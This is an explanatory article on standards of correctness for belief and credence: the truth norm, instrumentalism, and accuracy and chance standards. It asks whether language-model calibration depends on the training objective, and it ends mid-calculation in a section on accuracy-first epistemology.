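# Standards of correctness for language model credences, and whether calibration depends on the training objective

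## What are belief, credence and calibration, and what does a language model output?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the ways a piece of text might continue. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and researchers often treat a model's probabilities as a measure of how sure it is of its answers. Philosophers commonly hold that a belief is correct when it is true, but a probability of 70% is not true or false in the same way. If it can be correct or incorrect, some other standard must apply. There is also a dispute over whether that standard depends on how developers trained the model.

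Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney" with a probability of 70%. The answer is wrong, because the capital is Canberra, but whether the 70% is also wrong can depend on the standard used to judge it. By one standard it is wrong because it is far from 0, the best probability for a false answer. A second standard is whether 70% of the answers the model rates at 70% are right, which a single case can't show. A third is whether the evidence available to the model supported 70%. Someone who thinks of the model purely as an imitator of text might call 70% exactly right if text of that sort names Sydney 70% of the time.

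### Belief, credence and standards of correctness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) says that to believe something, in the usual sense, is roughly to take it to be the case. This requires no reflection. Most adults believe that they have heads but hardly ever think about it. People believe propositions, which are what sentences express. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition, because they mean the same thing. The distinction between sentences and propositions is easy to neglect when talking about people, but much harder with language models, which work on pieces of sentences.

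Belief in this sense is all or nothing, so it doesn't capture how confident someone is. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, Jackson believes both that she will go to the gym later today and that the sun will rise tomorrow, but her confidence is about 0.8 in the first and very nearly 1 in the second. These numbers are credences, which are degrees of belief in a proposition on a scale from 0 to 1. An older tradition interpreted credences in terms of bets. On this view, someone who would pay up to $0.80 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and nothing otherwise, has a credence of 0.8 in rain. But people can be confident without caring to bet. Jackson cites a monk, invented by the philosophers Eriksson and Hájek, who is sure which mountain he is looking at but has no preferences, and so has no price he would pay for any ticket. Many epistemologists now treat credence as something close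 to ordinary confidence, which in real people may be vague or even incoherent.

A credence of 0.7 also may not be a belief *about* a probability. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes believing with 99% credence that Paris is in France, which is believing it very strongly, from believing that there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France. If the 70% in the Sydney case were a belief about a chance, we could ask whether the chance really was 70%, and what kind of chance we meant. If it is only the strength of a belief about Sydney, then only the proposition about Sydney can be true or false. Philosophers disagree about how belief and credence are related. Jackson describes some who reduce credences to beliefs about what is probable, others who reduce belief to credence above some threshold, and others who think that neither reduces to the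 other.

A standard of correctness is the condition a state must meet to avoid being defective as a state of its kind. Hofweber and colleagues illustrate this by comparing belief with imagination. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is making a mistake, even if the belief gives them useful confidence in the kitchen, whereas someone who only imagines it is not. Both states represent the world in some way, but only belief has truth as its standard. The truth norm is the claim that a belief is correct if and only if the believed proposition is true.

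"Incorrect" here is narrower than "irrational". A detective who follows strong evidence to the wrong suspect has an incorrect belief but may have reasoned very well. Whether a belief is incorrect is also separate from whether it is useful. A credence of 0.7 is therefore incorrect if it is defective as a credence, regardless of its effects or how sensibly the person or program arrived at it. The truth norm does not tell us when a credence is defective in this way, because it was written for states whose content is either true or not.

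### Calibration

Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days. If it rains on seven of them, her 70% forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the stated probability matches the observed frequency. If it rains on only five, she was overconfident about rain, and if it rains on nine, she was underconfident. Ten days are too few to judge her by, because even if each day had exactly a 70% chance of rain, independently of the others, it would rain on exactly seven of the ten only about 27% of the time. Researchers therefore need many more cases to measure calibration.

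Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. One dry day after a forecast of a 70% chance of rain does not show that the forecaster is miscalibrated, and the Sydney answer alone does not show that the model is. The result also depends on which set is chosen. A forecaster might be calibrated over a whole year but not in the thunderstorm season, and a model might be calibrated on trivia questions but not on arithmetic. The definition in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explicitly applies to any collection of predictions paired with outcomes, whatever produced the predictions, and its result depends on the collection.

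### What a language model computes

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, a model computes a number between 0 and 1 for every token in its vocabulary, and the numbers add up to 1. Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that each number is an estimate of how likely its token is to come next. Vocabularies contain about ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens, according to Aboulalaâ (2026) in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*.

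To write text, the program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Keeling and Street use the example of asking who directed *Fight Club*. The first draw may give "David", and the second may give "Fincher". The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If the model gave "David" a probability of 0.9 and then "Fincher" 0.95, the probability of "David Fincher" would be about 0.86.

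Where do the numbers come from? In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and score its prediction at every position. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | tokens before t)

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all T positions. A token given a probability of 0.7 has a loss of about 0.36, and one given 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6, so the loss is much higher when the model gave the actual next token a very low probability. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) in the direction that lowers the loss.

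Suppose that a phrase continues with "Paris" in 70% of its appearances in the training text. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. The loss would be 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.9. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of tokens in the text.

A model with only this training is a base model, and it continues the text it is given even when a user might want an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with text about gambling law, plant breeders' rights and a note about the calendar. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by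 post-training, which has four main methods.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss but changes the training text to prompts paired with good responses, often written by experts. The model learns to predict those responses token by token. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) writes the objective as the same sum of log probabilities that pretraining uses, taken over the chosen examples.

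Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people's choices between responses. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. The language model then writes whole responses, and the training algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same sort of data, pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, but adjusts the language model on them directly. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop.

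Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on answers that a program can check. The program decides the reward, for example by comparing the model's final answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running tests on code the model wrote. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) contrasts this with preference training, which uses a learned judge instead of a program.

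A finished assistant has usually been through more than one of these. Lambert describes the recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented model, as supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, then reinforcement learning on about ten thousand checkable prompts. Some recipes from 2026 also train a set of specialist models and then use them to train a single final model. A chat model therefore seldom has a single training objective, and anyone who claims that calibration does or does not depend on the objective has to specify which stage they mean.

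### The token "Paris" and the capital of France

A language model can spread its probability over different wordings of one proposition, so a low probability on a single token doesn't show that the model is uncertain about the answer. Suppose that a model, given the question "What is the capital of France?", puts a probability of 0.5 on the token "Paris". As Nakkiran and colleagues point out, it might also answer "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If "It" has a probability of 0.2 and "The" has 0.25, and both lead to Paris nearly every time, then about 95% of the model's answers say that Paris is the capital.

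A base model can give "Paris" an even lower probability. Lambert observes that it might continue the question with "What is the capital of Germany?", because questions often come in lists. The low probability would then reflect a guess about the kind of document rather than uncertainty about the capital of France.

A token can also have a high probability when the assertion it completes is false. If many people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that predicts their writing well will give "Sydney" a high probability where they would write it. Aboulalaâ considers it decisive that the event "this token comes next" differs from the event "this assertion is true", and he concludes that calibration on the first entails nothing about calibration on the second. That seems right as a point of logic, but the two kinds of calibration can still occur together, and Nakkiran and colleagues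 report that in base models they often do. When they grouped sampled answers by meaning, the share of samples that gave the most common answer tended to match how often that answer was right. This match needs explaining, because nobody had trained the models for it. The difference between the two events also nearly disappears in some formats, such as multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one token (A, B, C or D) and its probability does at least apply to a complete answer.

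"The model gives 70% to Sydney" is therefore ambiguous. The model may have written "70%" when asked how sure it was, answered "Sydney" in 70 of 100 repeated trials, or assigned the token "Sydney" a probability of 0.7. These numbers can differ for the same model and question, and whether any of them is a credence is disputed. We can measure calibration without settling that dispute, by comparing any of the three with how often the answers are right.

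### Three senses of independence

"Is calibration independent of the training objective?" sounds like one question, but people who ask it may have any of three claims in mind.

Definitional independence is the claim that we can define calibration without mentioning the training objective. For example, we can check the forecaster's record by comparing her forecasts with the weather, without knowing how her employer pays her. But someone must choose which events and cases to count, and choosing "the next token" as the event and the training text as the cases would indirectly bring training into the definition.

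Causal independence is the claim that calibration arises whatever the training objective. It is a claim about the effects of training, so answering yes to the definitional question does not support it. If a television station pays a forecaster by the size of her audience, she may start to forecast storms too often. The pay would then have made her calibration worse, even though the definition of calibration stayed the same. Nakkiran and colleagues' definition likewise applies to predictions from any source, yet they report that post-training language models with reinforcement learning breaks the calibration they found in base models.

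Normative independence is the claim that what counts as correct does not depend on the training objective. Facts about which objectives produce calibrated models do not settle whether this claim is true. Even if every objective anyone tried produced calibrated models, calibration might be only a by-product, like the sound of a heartbeat. All healthy hearts make that sound, but a silent heart that pumped perfectly would not be defective. And if only one objective ever produced calibration, it could still be the right standard for all the models that fall short of it, just as a guidebook with a wrong map is a bad guidebook even if the publisher cared only about the photographs.

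A definition also does not settle what is correct. The average length of a model's answers can be defined without reference to training, but that does not make any particular length correct. Hofweber and colleagues illustrate how the training objective might help determine what is correct. They argue that the internal states of a model trained only to predict text should be judged against that text rather than against the truth, so a false picture of the world would not be a defect in such a model if it helped with prediction. Someone could accept this and still agree that calibration can be defined without reference to an objective, or that a very different kind of training would also have produced it.

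## Is a belief correct or incorrect apart from practical ends?

A doctor's false belief about a drug is bad because patients may suffer. Other false beliefs do no harm. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, gives the example of the number of blades of grass on his lawn. Suppose a visitor glances at the lawn and comes to believe it has exactly 50,000 blades. The belief is false, but the visitor never mentions it or acts on it. By the truth norm, it is still incorrect. If that is a real defect, at least one standard for beliefs applies regardless of what anyone wants to achieve. Papineau thinks there is nothing wrong with such a belief, and that false beliefs are bad only when they deprive us of something we have other reasons to care about.

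### Three readings of the truth norm

The visitor would have made no mistake by only imagining 50,000 blades. According to Fassio (2011), in *Belief, Correctness and Normativity*, many philosophers think that belief's standard of truth also distinguishes it from assumptions, hypotheses and passing thoughts. They also take "correct" to mean more than "true", because calling a belief correct means that the believer has got something right, but they disagree about what this adds.

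One answer is that belief aims at truth, a phrase associated with Bernard Williams and David Velleman. Beliefs don't literally have intentions, so Papineau explains the phrase in terms of biological function. A desire for food has the function of producing actions that lead to food. A belief has the function of carrying information that helps a person choose actions that will satisfy their desires, whatever those are, rather than producing a particular result of its own. This is a claim about why natural selection favoured creatures with beliefs, and Papineau points out that it doesn't imply anything about what we ought to do. Selection also favoured hormones that make people aggressive in competition, but it doesn't follow that people ought to be aggressive.

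A second reading is that a norm governs belief. Ralph Wedgwood holds that anyone who judges a belief incorrect is committed to the view that they ought not, in some sense, to hold it. Nishi Shah and Velleman (2005) combine the two readings, arguing that to think of an attitude as a belief is to think of it as regulated for truth and to apply the standard that it is correct only if true.

On the third reading, which is Papineau's, "incorrect" is just what we call a false belief. He agrees that every false belief is incorrect in this sense, but thinks that calling a belief incorrect has no more bearing on what anyone should do than calling it false.

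The ordinary use of "correct" doesn't settle this question. Fassio notes that correctness, like obligation and unlike goodness, does not come in degrees. But we also say that a heart or a knife is working correctly without thinking that either has an obligation to do so.

### "Ought" and "may"

If the truth norm is a real norm, it should be possible to say what it requires. The obvious version is:

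A person ought to believe a proposition if and only if it is true.

Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi criticized the two halves of this version separately in 2007. The first half implies that if a proposition is true, you ought to believe it. But there are infinitely many truths, and some are too complicated for any human to think about, so the first half is false if people can only be obliged to do what they can do. The second half implies that if you ought to believe a proposition, then it is true. This means only that you have no duty to believe a false proposition, so the second half doesn't prohibit false beliefs.

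Whiting (2010), in *Should I Believe the Truth?*, grants these objections and replies that "ought" was the wrong word. It is correct to move a rook horizontally in chess, but that doesn't mean a player ought to, since another move may be better. It only means that the player may. Whiting's version is therefore:

A person may believe a proposition if and only if it is true.

The infinitely many truths are no longer a problem, because you are permitted to believe them but not required to. The second half now has some force, because if the proposition is false, you may not believe it, which means you ought not to. Whiting answers the question in the title by saying that you may believe the truth but don't have to, and that you definitely should not believe what is false.

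The harder cases for Whiting are propositions that nobody can believe truly, such as "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining". This could be true, but it would become false as soon as anyone believed it. A norm phrased with "ought" would require you to believe it when it is true, and so produce a false belief. Whiting's version only permits you to believe it, so you can comply by not believing it. Whiting admits that there is something "rather fishy" about a permission that disappears when someone uses it, and suggests restricting the norm to propositions that people can believe truly. The problem does not return just because each half of the sentence is believable on its own, since permission to do each of two things is not always permission to do both. For example, you may be allowed to hop on your left foot now, and allowed to hop on your right, without being allowed to do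 both at once.

Carr, in *Against the Truth Norm*, raises a different objection to norms of this sort. If the only rule is to avoid false beliefs, someone who suspends judgement about everything complies with it, while anyone who believes something risks breaking it. The rule would then make it irrational to believe anything. Whiting concedes that believing nothing would satisfy the aim of believing only truths, but says that belief may also be subject to other norms. That seems enough to defend the claim that false beliefs are incorrect. Similarly, the rule against moving rooks diagonally isn't flawed just because people who never play chess can't break it. Carr's objection is more serious for anyone who hoped the truth norm would also explain why knowing things is better than having no opinion.

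### Carr's case against the truth norm

Carr mainly argues against the claim that you ought to believe all truths and nothing else (or, for credences, that you ought to have credence 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood). This claim is stronger than the truth norm as this reference defines it. Carr's argument is meant to hold even for a mind that could consider every proposition, because the problem comes from beliefs about one's own beliefs.

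Carr works out what you ought to believe by asking what you would believe in an ideal situation. Suppose there is some truth you don't believe, such as the number of blades of grass on the lawn. It is also true that you don't believe it. If the ideal version of you believed every truth about your actual situation, they would believe the number and also believe that they didn't believe it. The second belief would be false, so on this interpretation the norm requires you to have a false belief.

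Perhaps the ideal version of you should instead know everything about their own situation. But they might be omniscient in a world without cats, so the norm would no longer require you to believe that there are cats, and it would require you to believe that you are omniscient.

A third proposal is that you ought to believe whatever you would believe if you were omniscient and everything else stayed as similar as possible. If you were omniscient, you would know a cure for cancer, and you would correctly believe either that you were going to share it or that you were strangely secretive. The norm would therefore require the actual you, who knows no cure, to believe one of these things, although presumably neither is true of you. Carr also considers a version of you who is omniscient only for a moment, with no time to act, and who would correctly believe that they were about to lose almost all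 their beliefs.

Carr concludes that no acceptable interpretation is likely to be found, but acknowledges that this argument is inductive and not a proof. One response is to apply the norm to each belief separately. You ought to believe the number, and you ought to believe that you don't believe it, but it doesn't follow that you ought to believe both. Carr replies that such a norm couldn't describe an ideal overall state of belief, which many epistemologists want as a standard for measuring everyone else's beliefs. That is a good reply to those epistemologists, but we only need a standard for one belief at a time to say that the visitor's belief about the lawn is incorrect. Carr's own view also allows some criticism of that belief, because Carr thinks true beliefs can be better than false ones even if this never creates an objective duty to have them.

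### From a correct belief to a duty

Even if a standard applies to each belief, it may not give the believer any duty. Ho (2018), in *The Normativity of Doxastic Correctness*, argues that philosophers have confused two claims. The first, which Ho accepts as a truism, is that a belief is correct *as a belief* if and only if it is true. The second is that it is correct *for a person* to hold a belief if and only if it is true. The second claim would imply that false beliefs are impermissible, but Ho denies that it follows from the first.

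Ho thinks part of the mistake comes from comparing belief with chess. Someone who moves a bishop horizontally has not made a chess move, so anyone who wants to play has to follow the rule. But a false belief is still a belief. Ho suggests that answering a question is a better comparison. If a stranger asks how much money is in your wallet and you say "None!" when there is some, your answer is incorrect. It is still an answer, though, and its being incorrect doesn't show that you shouldn't have given it.

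Other attitudes seem to work the same way. Despising Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, may be correct as a case of despising, because he was despicable. But many Christians and Buddhists think we shouldn't despise anyone, and would say it makes no difference whether Eichmann deserves it. Ho then describes a mother who wakes from a coma after a car crash with less than a week to live. Her family died in the crash, but she believes they are alive. Her belief is incorrect as a belief, but Ho thinks it would be wrong to say she is not permitted to have it.

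A defender of the truth norm could say that the mother has a reason to give up her belief, but that kindness outweighs that reason. Ho's cases don't conclusively rule this out, but they do show that the step from incorrect beliefs to impermissible ones needs a further premise, which the truism doesn't supply.

Constitutivism could supply the premise. It holds that the truth norm is part of what belief is, and that this explains why evidence gives us reasons to believe. Cowie and Greenberg (2018), in *Constitutivism about Epistemic Normativity*, see its appeal as a middle way in which norms of belief are neither brute facts nor dependent on what is useful.

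The main argument for constitutivism starts from how people deliberate. If you ask yourself whether to believe that it is raining, the question immediately becomes whether it is raining. Whether the belief would be pleasant or profitable seems irrelevant. Shah and Velleman call this transparency. Wishful thinking also produces beliefs, so transparency can't be explained by saying that beliefs respond only to evidence. According to Shah and Velleman, the truth norm explains both transparency and wishful thinking. When people deliberate about what to believe, they use the concept of belief and so apply its standard, which is truth. They aren't using the concept when they engage in wishful thinking, because it happens outside deliberation.

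Cowie and Greenberg reply that accepting a norm doesn't guarantee following it. People often judge that they ought to give to charity and then don't. To explain why deliberation is always transparent, constitutivists would have to claim that anyone who accepts the truth norm is automatically moved by it, which is implausible. If they claimed instead that only rational people are, they would explain only why rational deliberation is transparent, and the simpler view that rational beliefs are those that respond only to evidence would explain that just as well. This criticism weakens one of the main reasons for believing constitutivism, though it doesn't show that constitutivism is false.

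Papineau thinks that constitutivism wouldn't establish a duty even if it were true. He imagines a community of "schmelievers", who have states that track the world and guide action as beliefs do, but no general rule that such states should be true. If sensitivity to the truth norm is part of belief, schmelievers don't have beliefs, but it is hard to see what they are doing wrong. We can criticise a schmeliever's carelessness about medicine on moral grounds because it may hurt someone, but those grounds don't apply to carelessness about blades of grass, which hurts nobody.

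Papineau compares "unjustified" with a chess commentator's "best move". Suppose you don't care whether you win, and winning would badly upset your opponent. Moving your queen may still be the best move, but it doesn't follow that you ought to make it. Similarly, a guess about the lawn can be unjustified by the usual standards for beliefs without being something you ought to have avoided. Papineau also doubts that we could weigh a purely epistemic fault against anything else. He describes John, who has an untreatable cancer but feels well, believes he is healthy and never takes the test. Papineau asks how bad John's false belief would have to be to outweigh the distress he avoids, and suggests that if there is no answer, perhaps there was never anything to weigh.

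### Epistemic instrumentalism

Papineau's position is close to epistemic instrumentalism, the view that reasons to believe truly or on the evidence come from the goals that doing so serves. In *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Willoughby describes it as the claim that we should respect our evidence because this helps us achieve valuable ends. The view appeals to philosophers who want to explain norms without adding anything mysterious to the natural world, since it needs only goals and facts about how to reach them.

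But people's goals differ. Sharadin (2018) observes in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence* that if our reason to follow the evidence depends on our particular interests, we shouldn't expect everyone always to have that reason. Thomas Kelly made this into a well-known objection in 2003. The seminar handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) lists some of his examples. Kelly has no wish to know whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed, whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child, or whether a certain street in Bakersfield, California, is one-way. He also actively wants not to know the ending of a film he hasn't seen.

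Suppose someone in the cinema queue tells a man how the film ends. This strong evidence seems to give him a reason to believe what he heard, even though believing it will spoil the film. If so, he has a reason that serves none of his goals. Müller and Díaz, in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, describe objections based on cases like these as among the most prominent objections to instrumentalism.

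An instrumentalist might say that Kelly does want the truth about the film, but wants even more to enjoy it. This reply is less convincing in the case of Humphrey's siblings, because no competing goal explains Kelly's indifference. The instrumentalist might also say that trivial truths sometimes help us discover important ones, but Kelly can choose examples where they don't.

Even if belief aims at truth, that also doesn't show that Kelly acquires the goal of truth from his beliefs. Kelly points out that hearts have the function of pumping blood, but it doesn't follow that everyone with a heart has the goal of pumping blood. And evidence can give someone a reason to believe something before they have any belief about it.

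Hilary Kornblith's version of instrumentalism relies on a more general goal, which is to have reliable ways of forming beliefs. Anyone with any goals has a reason to want this, because they need to work out how to achieve those goals and false information makes that harder. This helps with Humphrey, because we can't usually tell in advance which facts we will need, and a habit of following the evidence only on important subjects would be hard to maintain. But the argument supports the habit better than it supports each belief, because it is not obvious why the habit's general usefulness should still give us a reason when a particular fact will clearly never matter. Papineau makes a similar point about rules of thumb, which we no longer have reason to follow when we know that the reasons for them don't apply.

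Cowie (2014), in *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity*, defends the view by pointing out that following the evidence is useful and that we also have reasons to follow it. Instrumentalists can explain why these go together, because they think the usefulness gives us the reasons. If the reasons have nothing to do with usefulness, Cowie argues, the match is an embarrassing coincidence. Opponents might reply that truth explains both, since evidence points towards the truth and true beliefs help people act successfully. This explains why following the evidence is useful, but it explains why we have reasons to follow it only if truth already gives us reasons, which instrumentalists dispute. Cowie's argument therefore seems to support instrumentalism, although it doesn't make Kelly's cases any easier for instrumentalists to explain.

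Instrumentalism also has difficulty explaining how we criticise each other's beliefs. In an example from Stephen Grimm, described in the handout, someone idly counts the specks of dust on a desk, loses track and concludes that there are eighteen. Grimm thinks that when we call this belief unjustified, we are in some sense criticising the person and not just grading their technique. He therefore proposes judging beliefs by the practical goals of everyone who might rely on them. But this would give us a duty to preserve anything that could possibly be useful to others, and the handout's objection is that it would then be wrong to crumple a scrap of paper in case somebody needed it. Dyke (2024), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the problem of epistemic blame*, argues more generally that most forms of instrumentalism have trouble explaining why people sometimes deserve blame for how they form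 beliefs.

Susanna Rinard goes further than the instrumentalists, who usually try to explain why evidence gives us reasons for belief. In *Equal Treatment for Belief* (2019), she argues that we should answer "What should I believe?" in the same way as "What should I do?". On her view, the benefits of having a belief can themselves be reasons to have it, just as the benefits of exercise are reasons to exercise. John's peace of mind would then count directly in favour of his belief that he is healthy. The usual objection is that people can't believe things for such reasons. If someone offered you $1,000 to believe that the lawn has an even number of blades, you probably couldn't. Rinard denies that this rules out practical reasons for belief.

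### When nothing depends on the truth

The visitor's belief about the lawn was false and a guess. Whiting holds that the visitor ought not to have it, even though it is harmless. Constitutivists agree that the norm applies, because they think it is part of having a belief at all. Carr rejects any objective duty to believe the truth, but can still say that a true belief would have been better and that guessing was irrational. Ho calls the belief incorrect as a belief, but wouldn't conclude from this alone that the visitor did anything wrong.

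The positions based on goals offer fewer grounds for objection. Kornblith can criticise a habit of guessing, since it will sometimes lead to harmful mistakes, but it is harder to see how he could criticise this one guess. Rinard would object only if the belief had some bad effect. Papineau would call the belief false and unjustified by the usual standards, but would say the visitor had done nothing wrong.

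They could all accept, however, that the belief is false and in that sense incorrect, which we can judge without knowing the visitor's goals. They disagree about whether its being false gives the visitor any reason to have believed something else. Ho and Papineau make a strong case that falsity alone doesn't, while Kelly's examples make it hard to believe that evidence gives us reasons only when we want to know the answer.

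## Can a degree of belief be correct or incorrect?

Suppose the visitor to Papineau's lawn has a credence of only 0.7 that it has exactly 50,000 blades of grass. The proposition is false, but the credence is neither true nor false, so it isn't incorrect even in Papineau's undemanding sense. Some philosophers have argued that belief is more than high credence, because being very confident of a falsehood doesn't make anyone wrong. Their argument also makes it doubtful whether a credence can be incorrect.

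### The Correctness Objection

Believing something can't be the same as having a credence in it above some threshold, say 0.98. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath consider someone with a credence of 0.99 in a proposition that turns out to be false. If you told her she had been wrong, she could reasonably reply that she took no stand on whether it was true, since she gave it a high probability but also gave some probability to its being false. Someone who had believed the proposition couldn't say this.

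Fantl and McGrath used this argument against a fixed threshold. On their own view, the credence you need for belief depends on what is at stake. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder replied that a threshold that moves with the stakes doesn't help, because the confident person could defend herself in the same way. They argue that an attitude that allows for a proposition's being false can't be what makes you wrong about it, and every credence below 1 allows for that. They think a belief is an automatic tendency to treat a proposition as true in your reasoning, which you can override when the stakes are high. On this account, you are wrong when the proposition is false because you have been reasoning from a false picture of the world.

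Buchak draws the same contrast in *Belief, Credence, and Norms*. If one person believes a proposition and another is merely confident in it, and both learn that it is false, only the believer thinks he was incorrect. Buchak also argues separately that belief isn't high credence. In one legal example, a blue bus hits a woman's car at night, and the woman can prove only that one company runs 80% of the city's blue buses. A credence of 0.8 that the company's bus hit her seems reasonable, but Buchak thinks we wouldn't believe it, and most courts would not find against the company. In a second case, two companies each run half of the city's green buses, and an eyewitness who is right 75% of the time identifies one of them. Buchak thinks we would believe this witness, although our credence would be lower than in the first case.

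Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, describes Lottie, who has one of the 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. She forms no belief about whether her ticket will lose, but she knows that its chance of losing is 0.9999, and her credence matches. Her ticket wins. Williamson says that she isn't mistaken about anything, since her belief about the chance was true. He thinks that even a credence of 1 in something false can involve no mistake. In his example, Indira knows that a fair coin will be tossed infinitely many times and that the chance of at least one tail is 1, so her credence in at least one tail is 1. Every toss comes up heads, which has a probability of 0 but is possible. If Williamson is right, Ross and Schroeder have not quite explained why confident people aren't wrong, because Indira had a credence of 0 in what happened.

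Lee, who defends the view that belief is high credence, replies that both versions of the objection can be interpreted in several ways and that it fails even on the most charitable interpretation. The examples do seem to favour the objection. Lottie knew the exact chance, so it is hard to see what she should have done differently. But suppose a political pundit is 99% sure, on a hunch, that a candidate will lose, and she wins. Most people would say he got it badly wrong, and "I only gave it a high probability" would be a feeble defence. They would judge a colleague who had been 60% sure less harshly.

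I think of these cases as showing only that a confident person isn't wrong in the way a believer is.

They don't show that nothing can be wrong with a credence. Credences would need their own standard even if Lee were right. Under the truth norm, credences of 0.99 and 0.999 in a falsehood would then be equally incorrect, and the norm still wouldn't apply to a credence of 0.7, which is too low to be a belief.

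### Truth, chance and evidence

Suppose Nora is about to draw a ball from a bag without looking. According to the label, which she has good reason to trust, the bag contains 70 red balls and 30 blue ones. The factory made a mistake, and the bag actually contains 90 red and 10 blue. Nora's credence that she will draw a red ball is 0.7, and she draws a blue one.

If the standard is closeness to the truth value, her credence was much too high, because the best credence in a falsehood is 0. If the standard is match with objective chance, it was too low, because the chance of red was 0.9. If the standard is match with the evidence, it was exactly right. (Frequencies offer another standard, but calibration applies to sets of credences, so it can't settle whether this one was correct.)

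If correctness is closeness to the truth, it comes in degrees. Buchak accepts that credences can't be true or false, but points out that if a proposition is true, a credence of 0.99 in it is closer to the truth than a credence of 0.1. This fits the pundit and his colleague well. But if "correct" means perfectly close, only credences of 0 and 1 can be correct, and a credence of 0.7 is incorrect whether or not the proposition is true. Fassio observes that correctness doesn't come in degrees, so "accurate" seems a better word for this standard, and most of its supporters use it.

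Alan Hájek has suggested that agreement with objective chance is to credence what truth is to belief. This would allow a credence of 0.7 to be fully correct, and it explains why Lottie seems to have made no mistake. A credence either matches the chance or doesn't, although we can also measure how far off it is. But many propositions have a chance of either 0 or 1. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz 2025) discusses Amy, who has a credence of 0.5 that a courier has already delivered her package. Whether the courier has delivered it is already settled, so the objective chance is 0 or 1. The chance that Sydney is the capital of Australia is also 0 or 1, so for most factual questions, a credence matches the chance only if it is 1 for a true proposition or 0 for a false one.

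Credences about past events can be judged by whether they match the evidence, just as credences about future events can. But this looks more like a standard of rationality than of correctness. The detective who follows strong evidence to the wrong suspect has a rational but incorrect belief, and Nora's position seems similar. There may also be no fact about exactly how strongly some evidence supports a proposition. Lennertz asks how probable our evidence makes it that it rained in Rome on 1 January of the year 0, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out.

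Lennertz himself defends a different idea, that every credence is a thought about how probable the evidence makes something. Amy's credence of 0.5 is then the thought that, on the evidence, her package is 50% likely to have arrived. Hofweber and colleagues distinguished the strength of a belief from beliefs about chances, but Lennertz's proposal concerns evidential support. If he is right, credences have contents that are true or false, and the truth norm may apply to them after all. Correctness would be all or nothing, so if the evidence supported 0.71, a credence of 0.7 would be false.

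This view is attractive partly because it explains why it is irrational to be 75% confident of something and also 75% confident of its opposite. If the rules of probability are part of our concept of evidential support, the two thoughts contradict each other. The best-known argument against the view is a case from Jason Konek. A well-informed mathematician tells Amy that her package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical proposition is true. Amy knows that the proposition is either provable or refutable, so her evidence settles whether the package has arrived, but she can't tell which way. She might reasonably have a credence of 0.5, even though she knows that the evidential probability is 0 or 1.

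Lennertz replies that Amy only accepts that the probability is 0.5, meaning that she acts on it in this context without being committed to its truth. He leaves open whether such an acceptance is a credence. If it isn't, Amy's case is no counterexample, but it seems odd to say that she has no credence of 0.5. If acceptance is a credence, it is harder to use truth as a standard for credences, because people can accept something false without making a mistake, as engineers do when they use Newtonian mechanics knowing that it is strictly false. Konek's case is also awkward for the view that a credence is correct when it matches the evidence, since Amy's 0.5 seems reasonable but doesn't match her evidence.

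### Accuracy-first epistemology

Supporters of accuracy-first epistemology take closeness to the truth as the basic standard for credences and try to derive all the others from it. They hold that only accuracy makes credences epistemically good or bad in themselves, a view also known as veritism (Levinstein 2017, *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*). On this view, you improve your credences by becoming more confident of what is true and less confident of what is false.

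Accuracy-first epistemologists borrow their method from decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) describes how decision theorists assign a value to the outcome of each action in each possible state of the world, then use general rules to work out which actions are rational. Accuracy-first epistemologists replace the actions with sets of credences and the values with a measure of accuracy. One rule, dominance, forbids choosing an option if some alternative would be better in every possible state of the world.

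In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used dominance to argue for probabilism, the claim that rational credences obey the rules of probability. One of these rules is that your credences in a proposition and its negation should add up to 1. Suppose that you have a credence of 0.6 in A and also 0.6 in not-A. Exactly one of them is true, so if we add up the squared distances from the truth values, your total error is

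(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

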